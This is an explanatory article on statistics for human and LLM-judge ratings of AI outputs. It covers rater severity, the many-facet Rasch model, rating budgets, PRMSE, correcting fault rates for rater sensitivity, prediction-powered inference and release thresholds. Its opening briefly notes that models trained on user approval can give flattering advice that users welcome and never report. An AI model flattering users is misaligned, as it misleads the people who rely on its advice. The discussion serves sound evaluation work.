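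OpenAI still trains on what users prefer. GPT-5 in ChatGPT includes a router, a component that chooses the model for each request. According to OpenAI, the router learns from how often users prefer a response and when they switch models, but also from measured correctness. Correctness gives the training a standard that does not depend on approval, at least when questions have checkable answers, which requests for personal advice often do not.

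Feedback is safer to use when users point out possible failures and someone else judges them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but because it made more claims, its answers contained an error only 3% less often. Thumbs ratings alone could not have distinguished these two results.

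User reports help developers find errors that annoy people. A user who thinks they got good advice has no reason to report the conversation, so complaints will include few examples of welcome flattery. To find those, a developer has to sample conversations at random and have someone other than the user judge them.

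## Correcting for harsh and lenient raters: OpenAI's summary ratings re-analysed

Analysts can correct some rater errors after the ratings are in. If one rater scores everything a point lower than the others, a statistical model can estimate the gap and remove it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied such a model to summary ratings that OpenAI collected in 2020. Their adjusted ranking put summaries from two of OpenAI's models above human-written ones, though the evidence for the new order is weak. The method relies on differences between raters, so it can't detect a bias that all of them share.

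### Two rating habits and the level of agreement

OpenAI collected the ratings for research on using human feedback to train language models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters scored news article summaries from 19 sources. Seventeen were versions of language models, and the other two were the human-written summaries that came with the articles and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Raters gave each summary four scores from 1 to 7, for coverage of important content, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

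Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked for severity, a tendency to score lower than other raters, and centrality, a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. A rater who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s when others use the whole scale makes good and bad summaries look more alike.

Two or more raters had scored 371 of the summaries, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement with weighted kappa:

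weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores / average squared gap expected by chance)

Squaring makes a three-point gap count nine times as much as a one-point gap. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. Even for accuracy, which had the highest kappa, the average squared gap was half what chance would produce.

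Yet raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Most raters gave mostly 7s for accuracy, so chance would produce only small gaps between scores, and the 22.6% of cases in which scores differed by two points or more were enough to lower kappa. In some of those cases, one rater may have missed an error. The instructions capped accuracy at 5 for a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, so a rater who overlooked the statement could give a 7 where a colleague gave a 5.

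### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where examiners also differ in how strictly they mark. It treats each influence on a score as a separate "facet":

log-odds of the next higher score = output quality − item difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower, such as 6 rather than 5. A log-odds of 0 means the two scores are equally likely, and 2 means the higher score is about 7.4 times as likely as the lower.

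The evaluation is meant to measure output quality. An "item" is one of the four qualities on the rating form, and its difficulty is higher if raters seldom give it high scores. Rater severity lowers the chance of a higher score at every step. The step threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. For example, moving from 6 to 7 may take a greater improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

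Suppose a summary has a quality of 2, the item's difficulty is 0.5 and the threshold between 5 and 6 is also 0.5. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds of a 6 rather than a 5 are 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 2, so a 6 is much more likely. Working in log-odds also accounts for the scale's upper limit of 7. Both raters may give an outstanding summary a 7, so adding a point to every score from the harsh rater would overcorrect.

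Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated separate thresholds for each rater and used the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds to measure centrality, the tendency to avoid extreme scores. A rater with this tendency gives a 7 only to a superb summary and a 1 only to a dreadful one, which puts the thresholds far apart, so a larger standard deviation means more centrality. One passage in their paper describes the spacing the other way round, but the rule they applied is correct.

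### Why raters must score some of the same outputs

Suppose a harsh rater scores only summaries from source A, averaging 4.5, and a lenient rater scores only summaries from source B, averaging 5.5. The one-point gap could arise because B's summaries are better, or because A's are better but its rater is much harsher. No calculation on these scores can distinguish between the two explanations.

Now suppose both raters also score the same 20 summaries, and the harsh rater averages 4.0 and the lenient rater 6.0. Because they scored the same summaries, the two-point gap must come from the raters, apart from random error. If we add one point to the harsh rater's scores and subtract one from the lenient rater's, A averages 5.5 and B averages 4.5, which reverses their original order.

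Splitting the gap evenly was arbitrary, because the shared summaries show that the raters differ by two points but not which of them is closer to the truth. Adding two points to the harsh rater's scores and leaving the lenient rater's alone would also put A one point ahead.

This correction also has some error. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated gap between the raters has a standard error of 0.32 points with 20 shared summaries. With only two, the standard error would be 1 point.

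The model can compare two raters who rated none of the same outputs, as long as each shares some outputs with a third rater. Random assignment also allows comparison, because raters who receive random samples from the same pool should have similar average ratings unless one is harsher than the other.

Assigning translations to raters carefully can prevent much of the distortion caused by harsh and lenient raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated repeated studies from professional translators' ratings of machine translations and measured how often a second study would agree with every significant difference in the first. Having the same rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled that rate for English–German, compared with assigning translations freely. Rescaling each rater's scores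 to the same average and spread also helped, mostly in studies that had assigned the work unevenly.

### How the ranking of summary sources changed

In OpenAI's data, most raters had severity estimates near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly harsh. Rater 10 also showed strong centrality for many of the sources.

T5, with 11 billion parameters, had the highest average score of the language models, between the scores of the human-written summaries and the three-sentence baseline. A 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on example summaries of similar news articles came second. A model of the same size that OpenAI had trained with human feedback came third.

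Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a simpler statistical model without rater terms, which moved the human-feedback model to second place. With the rater terms included, that model and a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model ranked above all other models and the human-written summaries. T5 and the model trained on example summaries followed. Models with no training in summarisation ranked near the bottom throughout.

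The researchers conclude that average scores misrepresented the sources, because some had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or favoured the middle of the scale. For the larger human-feedback model, they cite severe scoring and Rater 10's tendency to favour the middle of the scale.

### Why the new order is uncertain

Such a large change is surprising, given how OpenAI collected the ratings. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated. Where that happened, a harsh rater lowered every source's scores alike, so correcting for severity should hardly have changed the order. But the sets can't all have been complete, since 6,312 ratings of 639 articles come to about ten per article. One way to check the new ranking would be to compare two sources only on articles where the same rater scored both.

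A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately for each source. Adding 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every rater's severity doesn't change the predictions, so each fit needs an arbitrary zero point. Analysts often set the average severity to zero. If all of one source's raters were harsh, a separate fit would then treat them as average and underestimate the quality of that source's outputs.

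The paper does not explain how the researchers put the 19 scales on a common zero. They tried a model with source as an extra facet, but could not estimate it. A simpler alternative would be to fit one model to all the summaries, with one severity for each rater, and then average the quality estimates by source.

Separate fits also left little data for each estimate. Fifteen raters and 19 sources make 285 combinations, with an average of about 22 ratings each. From those ratings, the model had to estimate the rater's severity and six thresholds, although most raters rarely used the low scores. The same rater's estimated severity varied from source to source, which may be noise, or some raters may really have disliked particular sources' style.

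Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept. Their analysis shows that the ranking depends on the statistical method, but without expert-checked reference labels, it can't show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

A less ambitious use of the model is to find raters who need retraining. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging those in the most extreme 5% for severity or centrality. This rule would flag someone even in an excellent team, so a supervisor would still have to read the flagged rater's work. Rater 10, for example, may have been the only one who noticed certain faults.

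### A length bonus that every rater gives

Now suppose that every rater gives longer summaries a bonus. The model becomes:

log-odds of the next higher score = (output quality + length bonus) − item difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

The ratings determine only the total in brackets. A summary with a quality of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.4 receives the same ratings as one with a quality of 1.4 and no bonus, so the model estimates a quality of 1.4 for both. Its predictions still fit the data well, and no rater looks unusual.

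A separate length term doesn't solve this, because each output has one length and already has its own quality estimate. Arena's style control can estimate a weight for length only because it gives each language model a single strength across many answers.

If raters differ in the bonus they give for length, we can estimate the difference by adding a term to the model for each rater's response to length. Suppose one rater adds 0.2 for every hundred words and another adds 0.6. The second rater's scores will rise faster with length, and the gap between the two raters' terms will be 0.4. But bonuses of 0 and 0.4 would produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the first rater is unbiased.

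An outside scale can serve as a fixed reference for measuring raters' severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured how nine language models departed from a scale that human raters had established for hateful comments. This let them estimate how severe each model was relative to people, and how much that severity changed with the question or the group a comment targeted. However, any bias the human raters shared became part of the standard.

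A good fit doesn't show that the quality estimates are valid. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model once to scores from eight human raters and once to scores from 17 LLM judges, all for the same 1,600 summaries. Both fits passed the usual checks, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.95, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37.

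Random error explains little of the mismatch. The standard correction used in Hardy's *All that Glitters* (2025) divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Here it raises the correlation only from 0.37 to about 0.41 (0.37 / √(0.86 × 0.95)), so the people and the LLM judges must have been responding to partly different things. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the larger judges, the correlation rose to 0.69, so the choice of raters and judges mattered a great deal.

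A halo effect can also make the model look more suitable than it is. The model assumes that the four scores reflect one underlying quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish supported this assumption by showing that the scores rose and fell together, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of 1. But the scores would also move together if raters' general impression of a summary influenced all four. Even without a halo effect, combining the scores is risky when accuracy matters most, because high scores for coherence and coverage can make up for a false statement.

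### More outputs or more raters for each output

A fixed budget forces a choice between rating more outputs and collecting more ratings of each. For a system's average score, the squared standard error is roughly:

(variance between outputs / number of outputs) + (variance of random error / total number of ratings)

The budget fixes the second term, so spreading the ratings over more outputs reduces the standard error. Suppose both variances are 1 and the budget allows 1,000 ratings. The standard error is 0.045 points with one rating for each of 1,000 outputs, and 0.105 with ten ratings for each of 100 outputs. In simulations, Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings for half as many documents. Their raters were experienced professionals, so the result may differ for crowd raters.

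Google researchers recommended something different for subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises simulations from *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues. The simulations compared two imaginary models, one of which matched human responses slightly better, and tested which numbers of outputs and raters per output were enough to tell them apart reliably. Adding outputs generally helped more when models were scored on agreement with the majority vote, but adding raters helped more when they were scored on how well they reproduced the full range of opinion. In the second case, studies often needed more than ten raters per output. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

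That figure depends on how different the two models are and how consistent each rater's habits are. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), tracked each rater across outputs instead of treating every rating as independent. For one measure of the range of opinion on chatbot safety, the best use of 1,000 ratings changed from 40 raters on each of 25 conversations to 100 raters on each of 10. The comparison was easy because the researchers had randomly altered 30% of the worse model's responses. When they altered 20%, the test needed 2,500 ratings.

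The recommendations differ mainly because the studies measure different things. Estimating what share of users would find an answer offensive requires many raters for each answer, while estimating a system's average quality usually requires more answers. However, if every output is rated only once, raters cannot be compared on the same outputs, so it is worth rating some outputs twice. For example, 1,000 ratings could cover 800 outputs once and another 100 twice.

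None of these plans reduces a bias that raters share. Google's simulations use human responses as the standard and test whether a repeat study would reach the same result. It can do so even if raters in both studies favour longer outputs.

### Testing an automatic scorer against noisy ratings

Random error in human ratings also makes automatic scorers, such as LLM judges, look worse than they are. A scorer that gets an output exactly right will still seem wrong if the human rating is off. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a measure that corrects for this, called the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

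PRMSE = 1 − (scorer's mean squared error against true scores / variance of true scores)

In this formula, an output's "true score" is the average it would get from an unlimited number of independent ratings. Nobody can observe that average, but two ratings of each output are enough to estimate the size of the random error. Suppose ratings have a variance of 1.0 and the average squared gap between two raters is 0.8. Each rater contributes half of that 0.8, so the error variance is 0.4 and the variance of true scores is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

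If the scorer's mean squared error against single human ratings is 0.52, then 0.40 of that comes from the raters and 0.12 from the scorer. PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.80. R², the equivalent figure without the correction, would be 1 − 0.52/1.0 = 0.48.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on simulated data with known true scores. The same scorer's R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on how well the human raters agreed, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. PRMSE is therefore useful for comparing scorers tested on different sets of ratings, but it doesn't change the ranking of scorers tested on the same set. The researchers advise having two ratings for at least 1,000 outputs, or about 500 if raters agree well.

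PRMSE assumes that rating errors average out to zero, so it counts a bonus shared by all raters as part of the true score. Suppose every rater adds the same length bonus, which is unrelated to quality, and that quality and the bonus each have a variance of 0.25. The "true scores" then have a variance of 0.5. A scorer that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would have a mean squared error of 0.25 and a PRMSE of only 0.5, while one that also reproduced the length bonus exactly would have a PRMSE of 1.

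## Ratings compared with a threshold: rare faults and expert-checked samples

When a company compares a fault rate with an escalation threshold, the decision depends on raters noticing something they seldom see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in a field experiment, reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. On DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for medical data, 290 people judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. One in five images did. A third of the images each rater saw came from a separate set with known answers. Raters got feedback on those, and their scores on them decided who won prizes of up to $30.

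Some raters answered yes or no, and others gave a probability on a slider. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some groups and 50% for others. When raters answered yes or no and 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, majority votes of nine raters missed 28% of the blasts. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Adding raters does not always help, because a majority vote makes misses more common when most raters overlook the fault, as with the crowd's labels for factual errors. Epping and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which one group of students knew that only 10% of the images showed blasts. These students missed 51% of the blasts on average, and majority votes missed more as the number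 of voters rose from one to seven.

### Recalibrating against known cases

Raters missed the fewest blasts when they gave probabilities and the researchers recalibrated them, which means adjusting them to match how often the images with known answers really showed blasts. The adjustment works on log-odds, as the Rasch model does, and has two parameters, α and β:

log-odds of adjusted probability = α × log-odds of stated probability + β

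Changing β moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing α makes them more or less extreme. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, a stated probability of 40% becomes 64%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

The researchers recalibrated each rater's probabilities and then recalibrated the average of nine raters. In the group whose feedback images included 20% blasts, this cut misses from 28% to about 9%, with false alarms on only about 3% of the other images. Some of that drop came from using the slider, because averaged probabilities missed fewer blasts than yes/no votes even without recalibration.

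Adjusting only the individual raters' ratings made the results worse. The averages were much too low and missed about 55% of the blasts. In one set of labels, roughly three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that each rater had seen too few known cases for a stable correction. Adjusting the averages themselves fixed the underestimates because it used the known cases from all the raters.

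This experiment is about labelling data, not rating AI outputs. Its percentages don't carry over, because the task was purely visual and the images had no length, tone or polish to distract raters. But it probably holds for AI outputs too that raters who seldom see a fault may overlook it when it appears, and that an evaluator can measure how often this happens by including cases with known answers.

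### How the worse model can pass

Suppose a company escalates a model for further review if raters mark more than 2% of its outputs as having a fault, such as dangerous medical advice. Raters wrongly mark 0.2% of each model's sound outputs as faulty. They catch 90% of model A's faults but only 60% of model B's, because B's polished writing makes its mistakes harder to notice. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs from each model.

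| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 220 (2.2%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| Faulty outputs that raters mark | 198 | 150 |
| Sound outputs that raters mark | about 20 | about 20 |
| Observed fault rate | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Decision | Escalated | Passed |

The company escalates the better model and passes the worse one. Because the error is systematic, collecting more ratings would only make the company more confident in its mistake.

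A's observed rate is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. Raters miss 22 of its faults and wrongly mark about 20 sound outputs as faulty, so these errors nearly cancel out. They would not cancel at a different fault rate. If A had 500 faulty outputs, raters would miss 50 and wrongly mark only about 19 sound ones as faulty.

### Correcting the observed rate

The observed rate combines the faults that raters catch with their false alarms:

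observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For B, this is (1.695% − 0.2%) / (60% − 0.2%) = 2.5%, so the company should have escalated it.

The formula comes from disease screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, and the algebra is the same for people. They stress that sensitivity is itself an estimate, so the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty about it. If the false positive rate is known exactly, the standard error is approximately:

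√[observed × (1 − observed) / number of ratings + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of known faults] / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the company rated 5,000 of B's outputs and estimated sensitivity from 100 known faults. The two terms in the square root are then 0.0000033 and 0.0000015, and the standard error is 0.37 percentage points. The 95% interval for B's true fault rate is about 1.8% to 3.2%, which includes the 2% threshold. B may well be over the threshold, but the corrected estimate is not precise enough to confirm it.

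Increasing the number of ratings to 50,000, with the same 100 known faults, would narrow the interval to about 2.1% to 2.9%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the sensitivity estimate, and only more known faults could reduce it.

Evaluators also need to measure the false positive rate carefully when faults are rare, because almost every output is sound. At a false positive rate of 2%, raters would mark 2% of a faultless model's outputs as faulty. Very low rates are hard to measure. If raters judge 500 sound outputs and raise no false alarms, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.6%, the corrected estimate for B would be 1.8%, below the threshold.

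### Why each model needs its own sensitivity estimate

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the known cases contain a different share of faults from the outputs being tested, as long as a rater's chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on anything else, such as which model wrote the output. In the example, that chance does depend on the model, so sensitivity can't be measured once and reused for every model to save work. Correcting B's observed rate with A's sensitivity of 90% gives 1.7%, and B passes again.

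Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut with LLM judges. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Fiedler summarised the judge's ability with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. J is 0 when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 when it never errs. On biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

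Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other model. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the error worse because it divides by J, which is small. This magnifies every mistake in the numerator, including the use of the wrong model's error rates.

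Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. No formula can recover much from ratings when raters can barely tell good outputs from bad ones. On mathematics questions, J did not differ significantly between the two models, yet using the same error rates for both put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the true difference was close to zero. A non-significant difference in J is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models.

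Hosking and colleagues' experiment with tone suggests that human raters' sensitivity can vary just as much with style. At a sensitivity of about 10%, roughly the crowd's upper limit for assertive outputs, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 1 percentage point in the corrected rate. If training has changed how a model writes, the new version may also need a new sensitivity estimate.

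### Finding known faults

The cheapest way to get known faults is to edit errors into a model's own outputs. The edits preserve the model's style, but they may be less subtle than its real mistakes. If raters catch 80% of the planted faults and only 60% of the real ones, B's corrected rate comes out at 1.9%, just under the threshold.

Because of the prevalence effect, raters who take a separate test in which half of the outputs are faulty will probably be more alert than in their normal work, so the test will overstate their sensitivity. Mixing 100 planted faults into 5,000 of B's outputs is safer because it raises the share of faulty outputs only from 2.5% to 4.4%. Epping and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring raters on a set with a realistic share of rare cases, even if their feedback comes from a more balanced set.

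The alternative is to collect real faults by having an expert check a random sample. Faults found because a rater marked them can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because raters caught all of them by definition and the estimate would be 100%. At B's fault rate, an expert would need to check about 4,000 outputs to find 100 faults. Those checks alone would give an interval of about 2.0% to 3.0%, narrower than the corrected interval, so the company would hardly need the raters.

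Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the two approaches more generally. They had eight language models judge each other's answers and calculated how many human labels the correction would need to match the precision of checking a random sample directly. The correction needed fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a benchmark that combines text and images. These figures assume that evaluators can obtain right and wrong examples at will, so the real savings would be smaller.

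But wrong answers were common on those benchmarks. For model B, the same formula suggests that the correction would need little more than a third as many expert labels as direct checking. The correction therefore has the advantage when faults are rare and the false positive rate is very low, provided that someone can supply realistic planted faults.

### Which outputs experts should check

If planted faults aren't realistic enough, experts can instead use the ratings to choose which outputs to check. In the example, raters mark about 85 of B's 5,000 outputs as faulty. About 75 of these are faulty, as are another 50 among the 4,915 that the raters passed. Experts could check all 85 marked outputs and a random 1,000 of the others. They would expect to find about 10 faulty outputs in the random sample, which scales up to about 50 among all 4,915. The estimated fault rate is then (75 + 50) /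 5,000 = 2.5%. The same checks can be used to estimate the raters' sensitivity for this model, which is 75 / 125 = 60%.

Checking only the marked outputs would require far fewer checks, but it would correct only the 10 or so false alarms. The estimate would drop from 1.7% to 1.5%, further from the true rate.

Experts can also sample separately from groups defined by other features. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, which did not have to be accurate because it only determined the groups. Experts would check a random sample from each group, and each group's result would count in proportion to the group's size. A simple random sample of 200 answers would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points in estimated accuracy. In simulations with the same number of checks, sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error only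 slightly, to 2.5 points. Checking the same number of answers from every group raised it to 4.6 points, because most of the checks went to small groups.

An evaluator who suspects that raters overlook faults in long or assertive outputs could group outputs by those features and sample more heavily from the suspect groups. This gives a better estimate of raters' sensitivity in those groups, but the overall fault rate must still weight each group by its true size.

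### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap but unreliable labels with a few trustworthy ones. They had machine-learning predictions in mind, with uses in fields such as astronomy and ecology, but ratings can take the place of the predictions. For a fault rate, the estimate is:

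estimated rate = raters' rate in the large set + (experts' rate − raters' rate in the checked sample)

The part in brackets measures how far off the raters are on outputs that both groups have judged. Suppose raters judge 5,000 of B's outputs and mark 1.7% as faulty. Raters and experts both judge another 1,000, chosen at random. If the raters mark 17 of these as faulty and the experts find faults in 25, the estimate is 1.7% + (2.5% − 1.7%) = 2.5%.

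The raters' 5,000 judgements are useful because they reduce random error. The experts' 1,000 checks alone would also give an estimate of 2.5%, but with a wider interval. The width of the prediction-powered interval depends on how much the raters' labels differ from the experts' and how many outputs the experts check:

standard error = √[variance of (rater label − expert label) / expert checks + variance of rater label / ratings in the large set]

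The first variance is small if raters and experts usually give the same label. The table compares the designs for model B, assuming that experts make no mistakes.

| Design | Expert checks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, experts only | 1,000 | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 | 1.7% to 3.3% |
| All marked outputs and 1,000 others | about 1,085 | 1.8% to 3.2% |
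| Random sample, experts only | 4,000 | 2.0% to 3.0% |

Experts alone would need about 1,600 checks to match the prediction-powered interval, so the ratings save roughly 600 checks. The saving is worthwhile but limited because raters miss 40% of the faults. Even an unlimited number of ratings would only narrow the interval to about 1.8%–3.2%.

Unlike the sensitivity correction, prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about the raters' errors. If raters score polished outputs too highly, comparing their ratings with the experts' captures that effect. However, the experts must check a random sample of outputs from the model being evaluated, so the evaluator can't use planted faults or reuse the experts' labels for the next model.

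A later version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the ratings. If they contain little information, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the experts alone. In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ was the most dependable method when the judge was reasonably good. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value.

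### When experts miss faults too

All these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. If the experts miss a fifth of B's faults and raise no false alarms, they will find a fault rate of 2.0%. The combined sample and prediction-powered inference will also converge on 2.0%, however many outputs the experts check.

Expert false alarms raise the estimated fault rate. If experts catch 90% of the faults but wrongly mark 0.5% of sound outputs, they will report a rate of 2.7%, which is too high because the false alarms outnumber the missed faults. Having a second expert review everything the first one marked should remove most of the false alarms, and it takes little work when faults are rare. Finding the missed faults is harder because they are scattered among thousands of outputs that the first expert passed.

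Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator can correct for expert error with the same formula as for rater error, if the experts' sensitivity and false positive rate are known. Measuring these rates requires a set of outputs whose status is more certain than an expert label makes it, for instance because several experts have discussed each one or because someone planted the faults. Without such a set, a single expert label per output isn't enough to determine the true fault rate.

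*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes replacing reference labels with at least three imperfect labels for each item. Three raters can be enough because their labels provide as many equations as there are unknowns. The seven unknowns are the true fault rate and each rater's sensitivity and false positive rate. Three yes/no labels can form eight patterns, from "no, no, no" to "yes, yes, yes", and the frequencies of seven of them determine the eighth, which leaves seven equations. Two raters would provide only three equations for five unknowns.

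The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent given the output's true status. Egami and Shin relax this assumption by allowing errors with a shared cause, as long as the analyst has recorded that cause. Length and formatting, for example, are easy to measure and record. But if all three raters believe the same plausible false claim, the labels don't distinguish that output from a sound one, and the method will underestimate the fault rate. With four or more labels per output, the analyst can test whether the data fit the assumption. This test can reveal some shared errors, but not one that affects every rater in the same way.

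### Adding a margin to the threshold

B's interval of 1.8% to 3.2% includes the 2% threshold, so whether B passes depends on the company's rule. If the company escalates a model only when the whole interval is above 2%, B passes. If it releases a model only when the whole interval is below 2%, B goes to further review. The first rule favors the model when the evidence is uncertain, so a small or careless evaluation makes it easier to pass. The second rule gives developers a reason to collect better evidence.

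Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the second rule into a statistical test. They first convert the threshold for the true rate into one for the observed rate:

converted threshold = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × threshold

They then subtract a margin for random error in the ratings and in the estimates of the raters' error rates. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, a model whose true rate is exactly 2% has about a 5% chance of passing. The table shows the results for both models, with 5,000 ratings, 100 known faults and a known false positive rate of 0.2%.

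| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% threshold, converted to an observed rate | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Observed rate needed to pass, after the margin | below 1.7% | below 1.1% |
| Actual observed rate | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Both models now go to further review, as they should, but so will some acceptable models. A model whose faults were as hard to notice as B's would pass about half the time if its true fault rate were 1.5%, and about 96% of the time if it were 1%. More ratings and more known faults would shrink the margin, so more acceptable models would pass.

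A company might prefer a simpler fixed margin, for example by escalating every model with an observed rate above 1.5%. This would catch B. But if more polished outputs cut the raters' sensitivity from 60% to 40%, B's observed rate would fall to 1.2% and it would pass. A fixed margin is reliable only if sensitivity drops no further than its designers assumed.

Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or there are very few human labels. Their main illustration used a threshold of 25%, far above the 2% in this example. For low rates they suggest exact methods, which do not assume that estimates follow a bell curve. They also advise choosing the judge on separate data, because picking the one that happens to give a favourable result makes false passes more likely. Repeated attempts also make false passes more likely. If a developer submits ten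 versions, each with a true failure rate of 2% and an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### What developers would need to disclose

After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a release, but it did not specify how many testers must object or how often testers overlook a fault. This leaves room for judgement, which is reasonable for problems that nobody has defined in advance. However, outsiders can't calculate how likely the rule is to stop a faulty model.

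Fiedler's reporting checklist would make such a calculation possible for numerical thresholds. It was written for LLM judges, but most of it applies equally to people. Evaluators would report whether a rate is raw or corrected, the raters' sensitivity and false positive rate for each model, the number of reference labels used to estimate them, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval includes. In the example, B's observed fault rate of 1.7% would look reassuring against a limit of 2%, but if the report also gave the sensitivity of 60%, readers could work out that the true rate was probably about 2.5%.
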